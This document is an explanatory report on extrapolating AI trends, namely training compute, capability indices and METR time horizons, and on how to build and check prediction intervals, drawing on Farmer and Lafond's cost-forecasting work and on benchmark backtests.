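# Neural and hybrid forecasters against log-linear trends for AI compute and benchmarks, and how to check their prediction intervals

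## Which AI trends are extrapolated, and what would make one forecast better than another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters use expert surveys, prediction markets and trend extrapolation. To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a line to several years of data on a measure of progress and extends the line past the last observation. The trend is usually log-linear, which means that the line is fitted to the logarithm of the measure over time. A straight line on this scale implies that the measure grows by the same factor every year.

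Much of the data comes from the nonprofits Epoch AI, which keeps databases of AI models, chips and test results, and METR, which tests AI systems on long technical tasks. Forecasters mostly care about the frontier series, which is the record of the largest or most capable systems released up to each date.

### The series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input to AI progress and does not directly measure ability, but models trained with more of it have consistently performed better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times per year for that rate.

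A benchmark measures a model's ability on a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually as the percentage it gets right. These scores are awkward to extrapolate because they must stay between 0% and 100%, and a sloped straight line eventually leaves that range. Scores near either limit also give little information about ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Near the upper limit, benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, write that leading benchmarks often saturate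 within two years of release. A single benchmark therefore provides only a short series of scores that can be used for forecasting.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale with no maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the top score by mid-September 2026 was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The November dashboard shows the frontier rising by 14 points per year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points per year.

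METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability by how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human completion time. The time horizon is the completion time at which that chance is 50%. It does not measure how long the system itself works, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

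METR (2026) estimated in January that the frontier time horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days if the fit begins in 2023. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week. The trend describes work with checkable answers. In one of the more open-ended exercises that METR added, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

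The last series, algorithmic efficiency, is about how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model of a given ability took 100 units of training compute last year and takes 25 this year, efficiency has improved by a factor of four. Nobody observes this quantity directly, and the estimates are far apart:

- Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study of 231 models, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or a gain of roughly 2.8 times per year.
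- *The Price of Progress* (2025), which works from the prices charged for running models, arrives at about 3 times per year.
- Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of 6 times per year, but their figures run from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they use.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the central estimate in its title.

Some of this spread reflects different definitions, since running a model and training one are different uses of compute. The spread still matters a good deal for extrapolation, because over three years a gain of 3 times per year compounds to 27 times, while a gain of 60 times per year compounds to 216,000 times.

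### Why constant multiplication becomes a straight line

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold each year, as frontier training compute roughly has.

| Years elapsed | Quantity | Increase during the year | Base-10 logarithm | Increase in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.00 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 2.10 | 0.70 |
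| 4 | 625 | 500 | 2.80 | 0.70 |

The quantity curves upward ever more steeply on an ordinary chart, but its logarithm rises by 0.70 every year. The points therefore lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by the same factor. If the starting value is *y*₀ and the yearly growth factor is *g*, the value after *t* years is *y*₀ × *g*ᵗ. Its logarithm is log *y*₀ + *t* × log *g*, so the slope of the line is log *g*. Epoch AI's dashboard lists this growth as 0.7 orders of magnitude per year.

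For the ECI, forecasters fit the straight line to the index itself, which already behaves much like a logarithm. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points per year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 4.3 months, which is fairly close to METR's own recent figures.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period, but equal multiples need not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that task difficulty barely rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

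### From a trend to a date

To forecast a date from a trend, the forecaster picks a threshold and finds when the trend line crosses it. For example, if the threshold is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, and the frontier stood at 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon must grow 50-fold, or about 5.6 doublings. The line crosses the threshold in the summer of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, and in late 2029 at METR's long-run rate of 196 days. Errors in the starting level shift the date less than errors in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In this example, that shifts the crossing date by a little over four months at the faster rate.

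Forecasts based on compute need an extra step. After extending the trend in training compute, the forecaster has to estimate how much compute the ability in question requires, and that amount falls every year as algorithms become more efficient. In either kind of forecast, the trend line doesn't show what causes the trend. The cost of training has been rising 3.5 times per year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 525. Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue through 2030. Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in compute could slow their capability trend, and that AI systems doing AI research could speed it up. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the trend line. Sarma and colleagues cite an expert survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation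 of labor.

### What makes a forecast good

A trend line that closely fits past data may still forecast poorly. METR defends its exponential trend on the ground that it fits the models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, but this is evidence about the past. Adding adjustable parameters to a curve usually improves its fit, and a curve with as many parameters as observations can pass through every point and still miss the next one badly. METR makes a related point about logistic curves, which rise exponentially at first and then level off. When the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

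One forecasting method is better than another if it has higher out-of-sample accuracy, meaning smaller errors on observations that weren't used to fit it. Researchers can measure this without waiting for the future by fitting a method to data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what came next. Ho and colleagues did this for September 2024, a date they chose because it was unfavorable. A straight line fitted their capability scores well up to then, but its forecasts for the following year would have been slightly too low, as reasoning models spread.

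Accuracy also depends on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is made. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.) Epoch AI's interval for compute growth runs from 4 to 6 times per year, and forecasts based on its two ends differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 7.6 after five. A method that does well at three months can do poorly at three years, so a comparison between methods has to state the horizon.

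The forecasts so far are point forecasts, or single numbers. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future observation with a stated probability. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave both in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and her 60% interval ran from about 15 hours (20th percentile) to about 40 (80th percentile). By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. The work week that Faisal reports for November would be at about the upper end of her interval, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The measured outcome is also uncertain, as the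 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

One such result cannot show whether the forecaster's intervals are sound, because 60% intervals should miss about 40% of the time. Intervals are calibrated if, across many forecasts, the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals and about 95% inside the 95% intervals. The share of outcomes that falls inside is called the coverage. Few long-range AI forecasts have resolved, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses.

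A useful prediction interval is calibrated, meaning that it contains outcomes at the stated rate, and is otherwise as narrow as possible. An interval from one minute to a million hours would almost certainly have contained the time horizon at the end of 2026, but it would have been too wide to be useful. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks. For a planner watching for that event, an interval of 15 to 40 hours means that it is unlikely this year, while one of 5 to 500 hours doesn't settle whether it is likely. But if outcomes fall outside the narrower interval far more often than stated, the planner will be unprepared without knowing it.

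The width of an estimate's range can determine what a study can conclude. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself without more computers or human researchers. Pooling four estimates, he puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 2.5 times per year, with a range equivalent to 1.5 to 7.5. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, though he declines to treat that share as a probability. It occurs in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

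A straight line is one of the simplest forecasting methods. More complex alternatives include neural networks that learn from many series how to predict several steps ahead at once, and hybrid forecasters, which combine such a network with an older statistical model. These methods might detect a bend like the one in 2024 sooner than a line would, but they have many more parameters to estimate, and METR's January revision of the time horizon rested on new estimates for only 14 AI models. So it is an open question whether the added complexity would lower out-of-sample error on series like these. A second question, for the straight line as well as the alternatives, is whether forecasters' stated intervals contain the outcomes as often as they should.

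## How does a log-linear trend produce a forecast and an interval?

A fitted line gives one number for each future date. To put an interval around that number, a forecaster also needs a model of how observations depart from the line. Two common models give almost the same straight-line forecast, but their intervals differ greatly in width.

### Shocks that vanish and shocks that accumulate

Let *y*(*t*) be the logarithm of the quantity in year *t*. Regression on time treats each observation as a point on a fixed line plus an error:

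*y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *e*(*t*)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the yearly growth of the logarithm, and *e*(*t*) is an independent random error each year. An unusually large training run in one year has no effect on the next year's value, which still varies around the same line.

A random walk with drift builds each observation on the previous one:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t*−1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

The drift μ is the average yearly step and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. Writing out the steps from year 0 gives *y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + μ*t* + *n*(1) + … + *n*(*t*). The growth term has the same form as in the regression, but each shock now carries over in full to every later year. If a new data center lifts training compute to twice its expected level, every later year starts from the higher level.

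The two models therefore start their forecasts from different points. In the regression, the latest error does not help predict later ones, so the forecast for any future date is the fitted line at that date. In the random walk, the last observation already includes every shock so far, so the forecast starts there and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. Suppose the fitted line is now at 4.0 in powers of ten, the latest observation is 4.3, and estimated growth is 0.70 per year in both models. The regression forecast for next year is 4.7 and the random-walk forecast is 5.0, which is about twice as much compute.

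Least-squares regression and the random walk with drift also estimate growth differently. Regression uses every observation to estimate the slope. The random walk's drift is the average of the *m* past steps, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, because the values in between cancel. One odd value at either end therefore changes the drift directly.

Short series rarely show which model is right. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of 53 technologies, often with only 15 or 20 yearly observations each. They note that unit-root tests, the standard tests for whether shocks accumulate, work poorly on series that short, and they chose the random walk largely because it forecast better. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, had the same difficulty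 when relating costs to cumulative production. Their checks generally favored a model of yearly changes over a model of levels.

A close fit to a line does not rule out a random walk either. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) cites an R² of 0.98 for METR's regression of the logarithm of the time horizon on release date, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm. A random walk could easily produce an R² that high if its drift is large compared with its shocks, because it would then stay close to a straight line.

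### The Farmer-Lafond error formula

Farmer and Lafond work out how far a random-walk forecast is likely to miss. Let *T* be the year of the last observation and *h* the forecast horizon in years. The actual value at that horizon will be the last observation, plus *h* times the true drift, plus *h* future shocks. The forecast is the last observation plus *h* times the estimated drift. Subtracting the forecast from the actual value leaves

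error = *h* × (true drift − estimated drift) + *n*(*T*+1) + … + *n*(*T*+*h*)

The last observation has cancelled, and two sources of error remain. Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *K*. The variance of the error then follows in three steps:

1. The variances of independent shocks add, so *h* future shocks have a total variance of *hK*².
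2. The estimated drift is an average of *m* past steps, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift error by *h* multiplies its variance by *h*², which gives *h*²*K*²/*m*.
3. Past shocks cause the drift error and are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add.

The result is

error variance = *K*² × *A*, where *A* = *h* + *h*²/*m*

The term *h* comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term *h*²/*m* comes from estimating the drift, and it grows faster because an error in the slope moves the forecast further off each year. The terms are equal when *h* equals *m*, so with six years of past steps, drift uncertainty contributes as much variance as future shocks at six years ahead, and more beyond that.

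More frequent observations over the same six years barely help. Half-yearly steps would double *m* to 12, but a forecast five years ahead would cover 10 steps, each with half the variance. The total variance would be (*K*²/2) × (10 + 100/12), or 9.17*K*², the same as with yearly steps. If shocks accumulate, a longer record improves the drift estimate, but extra models released within the same years add little.

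The forecaster doesn't know *K* and has to estimate it from the spread of the past steps around their average. With few steps, that estimate can easily be too low by chance. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by dividing the error by the estimated *K* and by the square root of *A*. The scaled error follows a Student *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The 90% interval is then

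forecast ± *t* × (estimated *K*) × √*A*

where *t* is the distribution's 95th percentile. For *m* = 6 it is 2.015, compared with 1.645 for a normal distribution, so having to estimate *K* widens the interval by more than a fifth. The distribution of the scaled error is the same for every technology and horizon with the same *m*, which let Farmer and Lafond pool thousands of past forecasts to test the formula.

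### A worked example for training compute

This example uses the base-10 logarithm of frontier training compute, with a drift of 0.70 per year and six past yearly steps. The steps' standard deviation of 0.35 is illustrative, not estimated from Epoch AI's data. At five years, *A* is 5 + 25/6, or 9.17, and its square root is 3.03. The half-width of the 90% interval is 2.015 × 0.35 × 3.03, or about 2.14 powers of ten.

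| Years ahead | Forecast growth (powers of ten) | Half-width of 90% interval | 90% interval | Interval as a growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.06 to 1.46 | 0.9 to 29 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 0.60 to 3.60 | 4 to 3,900 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 2.14 | 1.36 to 5.64 | 23 to 430,000 |

The median forecast is growth by a factor of about 3,200 over five years. The interval is symmetric only on the logarithmic scale, so the factors above the median are much further from it than those below, which makes the mean higher.

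The interval for a date is also lopsided. The central forecast reaches 1,000-fold growth after 4.3 years, the upper edge of the 90% band after about 2.4 years, and the lower edge after about 9.1 years. The lower edge takes much longer because it rises slowly while the band is still widening.

The step deviation of 0.35 falls between two estimates extrapolated from Farmer and Lafond's data, in which technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. They fitted this relationship in two ways, and extending the fits to fivefold growth per year gives step deviations of about 0.31 and 0.54 powers of ten. This is a long extrapolation from costs to compute, though, and the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by a factor of only about 2.3 per year.

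The lower end of the one-year interval also implies that the frontier shrinks by about 13%, which is impossible because a record of the largest system so far can never fall. This happens because the model assumes normal shocks, which can be negative enough to outweigh the drift. A forecaster could cut the interval off at zero growth, or model the sizes of the frontier's jumps directly.

### When one shock affects the next

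The formula so far treats each year's shock as unrelated to the last. In practice a shock can take more than a year to play out, for example when a large chip order arrives partly this year and partly next. Farmer and Lafond extend the model to

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t*−1) = μ + *v*(*t*) + θ*v*(*t*−1)

where *v*(*t*) is a new independent shock and θ is the share of it that carries over into the following year's step. With a positive θ, good years tend to follow good years, and the full effect of a shock is 1 + θ times its initial size. The point forecast stays the same, but *A* in the interval formula gives way to

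[(1 + 2θ(*m*−1)/*m* + θ²) × *A* − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

which equals *A* when θ is zero. Farmer and Lafond could not estimate θ reliably for each short series, so they used one value for all the technologies. They chose 0.63, which best matched the size of their past forecast errors. In the compute example, that value leaves the one-year half-width almost unchanged at 0.75 but raises the three-year figure from 1.50 to 1.86 and the five-year figure from 2.14 to 2.75. These are rough numbers, because the extended formula is an approximation that works well only with more than about 15 past steps.

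Accumulating shocks can make a forecast quite uncertain even when the trend is steady. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10% per year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond, using 33 yearly changes and a θ of 0.63, estimated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

Measurement error has the opposite effect. If a test overstates one model's ability, the step up to that model looks too large and the next step looks too small, which makes θ negative. At θ = −1, each shock disappears completely after one period, and the model becomes a regression on time. The regression and the simple random walk are the same model with θ set to −1 and 0, respectively.

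There is good reason to expect shocks to training compute to accumulate, because companies keep the data centers they have built. METR's time horizons contain more measurement error. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until May 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure. A forecast that starts from the latest time horizon carries all of that measurement's error forward, while a regression line averages it with the errors in the others.

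### An interval for the slope is not an interval for the future

Published AI trends often come with an interval for the growth rate, such as Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 times per year for training compute. Over five years, those two rates multiply compute by about 1,000 and 7,800, or 3.0 and 3.9 powers of ten. The random-walk interval runs from 1.4 to 5.6 powers of ten and is almost five times as wide.

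An interval for a slope is a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about a fixed property of the trend. Its width shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. A prediction interval has to contain a future observation, which will depart from the trend even if the forecaster knows the slope perfectly. Multiplying the ends of a slope interval by five years therefore leaves out the shocks that occur during that time.

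The slope interval also depends on the error model. A regression that treats every AI model as an independent observation can give a very narrow interval from many models released in a few years. Under a random walk, models released close together share most of their past shocks, so additional models narrow the interval much less. In the compute example, the 90% interval for the drift alone is 0.70 ± 0.29 powers of ten per year, or growth of 2.6 to 9.7 times per year.

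The table compares the five-year intervals. The row for regression on time assumes that there are seven yearly observations and that the same step standard deviation of 0.35 comes from independent scatter around a fixed line. The scatter then has a standard deviation of 0.35/√2, or about 0.25, because each step contains the errors of two observations.

| What the interval includes | Half-width at five years (powers of ten) |
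|---|---|
| Epoch AI's range of growth rates | 0.44 |
| Regression on time: uncertain line plus scatter | 0.92 |
| Random walk: uncertain drift only | 1.44 |
| Random walk: uncertain drift plus future shocks | 2.14 |
| Random walk with θ = 0.63 | 2.75 |

Assuming that shocks accumulate rather than vanish more than doubles the interval's half-width here, although the central forecasts would be much the same. A forecaster who reports only the fitted line and its growth rate doesn't show which assumption they made.

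Intervals for METR's trend also differ in what they include. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days. It calculated this range by bootstrapping, which means randomly redrawing the data many times and refitting the trend each time. METR redrew the tasks, the families of similar tasks and the individual runs, so the range shows how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks. Over two years, the range corresponds to growth by a factor of 23 to 113.

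*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, resamples the AI models instead. It fits a log-linear trend to METR's time horizons, repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples of the models, and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the dates when the line reaches a working day, week, month or year. The study states that these intervals leave out uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Neither method adds future shocks. The study also follows METR in excluding models with measured horizons over 16 hours. This avoids unreliable measurements, but removing the highest values at the end of the series can pull the fitted line down.

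Some errors, such as human completion times that are all too high by the same factor, raise or lower the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. The interval for the doubling time can therefore be narrow even when the line's level is quite uncertain.

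### Scores with a ceiling

A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert the score *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), before extrapolating. The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Scores of 50%, 90% and 99% have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so the forecaster can fit a line to them, extend it and convert the result back to a score with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The straight line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens toward 0% and 100%.

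An interval that is symmetric in logits becomes lopsided in percentages. Suppose the best model scores 80%, a logit of 1.39, and the forecast for next year is one logit higher, with an interval of 1.5 logits on either side. In percentages, the forecast is 92%, with an interval from 71% to 98%. The interval extends 21 points below the forecast but only 6 above, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

The transformation also assumes a ceiling. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the correct transformation is ln(*p*/(0.95−*p*)). Suppose scores rose from 80% to 90% last year. If the transformed score rises by the same amount next year, the forecast is 95.3% with a ceiling of 100% and 93.5% with a ceiling of 95%. These forecasts are less than two points apart, but the score eventually reaches 96% under the first assumption and never does under the second.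 An interval computed with a fixed ceiling leaves out this uncertainty.

METR derives each time horizon from a sigmoid curve. Fithian explains that METR models the logit of an AI system's success rate as a straight line that falls with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend across models comes from the data, not the method.

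A bounded score and an unbounded time horizon can describe the same progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models a task as many independent steps, all of which the AI system must get right. If the system fails 1% of steps, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% raises accuracy per step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the task length to 138 steps at the same 50% chance. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially and the logit of accuracy rises almost in a straight line.

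Some forecasters expect the time horizon to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a sigmoid with an estimated ceiling to METR's time horizons as an alternative to the exponential. Early data can't determine the ceiling because, well before the bend, a sigmoid with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *t*₀ is almost exactly *L* × e^(*k*(*t*−*t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged, so both curves fit the early data equally well. The data can still rule out low ceilings, and the work-week horizon that Faisal reported for November excludes any ceiling below about 40 hours.

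### Exponential and hyperbolic fits

A hyperbolic curve bends upward on a log scale. An exponential has a constant doubling time, but a hyperbola's doubling time falls linearly to zero, at which point the curve reaches infinity. Its formula is *C*/(*t*c − *t*)^*q*, where *t*c is the date of this singularity and *q* sets how sharply the curve rises. In the best-known example, from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, November 13, 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). That date has passed without the predicted singularity.

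Hyperbolic growth appeals to AI forecasters because AI systems that speed up AI research could make the growth rate rise with the level of ability. METR's doubling times have also shortened, to 89 days in the fit that begins in 2024. But a log-linear trend that became steeper in 2024 would also produce shorter doubling times.

METR has preferred an exponential to a hyperbola since its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compared the two on only 12 frontier models. The exponential gave an R² of at least 0.96 with two parameters. Such a comparison is fair only if the forecaster measures both curves' errors on the same scale. Least squares on raw hours gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons, while least squares on logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight.

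Later data made it harder to choose the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results from early 2026 with four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. The straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon, gives a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033 for reaching a horizon of 125 years. The quadratic gives July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval is valid only if its shape is right, so a forecaster who isn't sure of the shape needs a wider interval than either.

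The same analysis also included a curve with a singularity. The Bayesian fit started with a range of plausible dates for the singularity, which was then updated with the data. The range barely changed, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

In the equation that Li and colleagues study, the growth rate is proportional to the level of ability raised to a power ε. If the current growth rate is *g*, the singularity is 1/(ε*g*) away. In their example, the initial doubling time is about 4.5 months and ε is 0.39, so the singularity is 17 months away. With the same *g*, it would be 65 months away if ε were 0.1 and 54 years away if ε were 0.01. If ε were zero, growth would be exponential and the singularity would never come. Li and colleagues prove that if values of ε just above zero are plausible, the average waiting time is infinite, even when a singularity is certain to happen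 eventually.

The estimate of ε depends on how much the trend curves, and with a dozen or so models, the last few largely determine the curvature. When a forecaster resamples the models with replacement, some samples include those last few several times and others leave them out. The slope of an exponential changes moderately from sample to sample, but a small change in ε can move the singularity by decades or remove it.

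METR's figures roughly show the size of the problem. The doubling time fell from 131 days to 89 days between two periods whose midpoints are about half a year apart. If it kept falling at that pace, it would have reached zero around January 2026. Keeping the 89 days fixed but replacing 131 days with the upper end of METR's interval moves that date to August 2025, and using the lower end moves it to the middle of 2027.

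A hyperbola can also forecast accurately for a while and then fail. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which AI progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI systems take over the work, and becomes exponential again at a much faster pace once each round of improvement can't get any shorter. A hyperbola could fit the accelerating phase closely and forecast well within it, but its forecasts would be far too high once the growth rate approached its upper limit.

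## How accurate have simple trend extrapolations been?

Researchers have tested log-linear forecasts thousands of times on the costs of older technologies. For AI, there are only a few small backtests and a handful of forecasts made in advance. The cost data are therefore the best evidence of how such forecasts usually perform, although most of those technologies improved far more slowly than AI.

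### Costs of past technologies

Farmer and Lafond ran a rolling-origin test of the random walk with drift. For each past year, they fitted the model to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. Such a short window gives a poor estimate of the drift, but it leaves more years to test on. They made 8,212 forecasts across 53 technologies, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

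Those 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Forecasts from neighboring years share most of their data, and long series supply far more forecasts than short ones. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year series for US milk supplies 1,270 forecasts, while a typical 13-year series for a chemical supplies 28. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave every technology equal weight. To account for the overlap, they simulated many datasets of the same size, made the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

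The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the random-walk formula predicts. With five past steps of data, the formula makes the typical error five times larger at ten years than at one. But the average squared error was about twice what the formula predicts for independent shocks, so the typical error was about 40% larger than predicted. If the errors otherwise had the predicted distribution, a 90% interval from this model would have contained only about 80% of outcomes.

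Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. With that value, the pooled errors from all technologies and horizons closely followed the predicted Student *t* distribution. The match is partly built in, because they chose the value to fit these same errors, but it is still some evidence for the model because a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once.

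When Farmer and Lafond estimated the carry-over from each technology's own history, the average was only 25%, and their test rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. Estimates from such short series are unreliable, which may explain the mismatch. Another possible explanation is that the drift itself changes over time, which would also enlarge the errors. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified.

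When Farmer and Lafond used the carry-over to adjust the point forecasts, the errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead. Extending the window from 4 past changes to 16 helped more, with errors falling steadily by about as much as expected if the drift were constant. They concluded that a forecaster should use the longest window available.

The choice of technologies makes these results look somewhat better than a forecaster could have expected at the time. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full period was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. A forecaster could not have known in advance which ones to drop. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to slightly overestimate progress, though few series are long enough to test this.

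### Forecasting from production instead of time

A trend line uses only the date, so a forecast based on a variable that plausibly drives progress might be more accurate. The best-known candidate is the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond and colleagues compared it with the random walk with drift on 51 of the same technologies. Their experience-curve forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

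Even with this advantage, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Lafond and colleagues' result agrees with a larger 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues, but not with an earlier study by Alberth, which found experience curves far superior.

The two methods gave similar forecasts because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant percentage rate. For solar modules, the natural logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 per year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall in the logarithm of cost of 0.121 per year, the same rate Lafond and colleagues estimated from cost and time alone. Adding up production over many years smooths out fluctuations, so the total provides little information beyond the date.

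Similarly, as long as training compute grows at a constant rate, an AI forecast based on compute will be hard to tell apart from one based on the date. Compute becomes more informative when its growth speeds up or slows down, but then the forecaster has to predict that change as well.

Lafond and colleagues, citing Nagy and colleagues, also note that fitting more than one parameter to series this short often makes out-of-sample forecasts worse. Any more complex method could have the same problem with AI data, since most AI series are even shorter.

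### A backtest on AI benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on AI benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, reasoning and instruction following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups (an expanding window).

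They compared six ways of forecasting the best score at a given time. The two direct methods fit an S-shaped curve to the scores, using either release date or training compute. The other four first forecast a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. One measure is Elo, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other is the first principal component, the single number that captures the most variation in models' scores across benchmarks.

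The table gives each method's typical error (root mean square) on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting a general measure of ability from the date, and then the benchmark score from that measure, reduced the error by about a quarter with Elo and a third with the principal component. One likely reason is that these measures rose almost in a straight line over time, while benchmark scores level off as they near their limits. The second step could also use data from all the models, since models behind the frontier also show how ability relates to a score. But predicting Elo from compute, and then the score from Elo, was the least accurate method of all.

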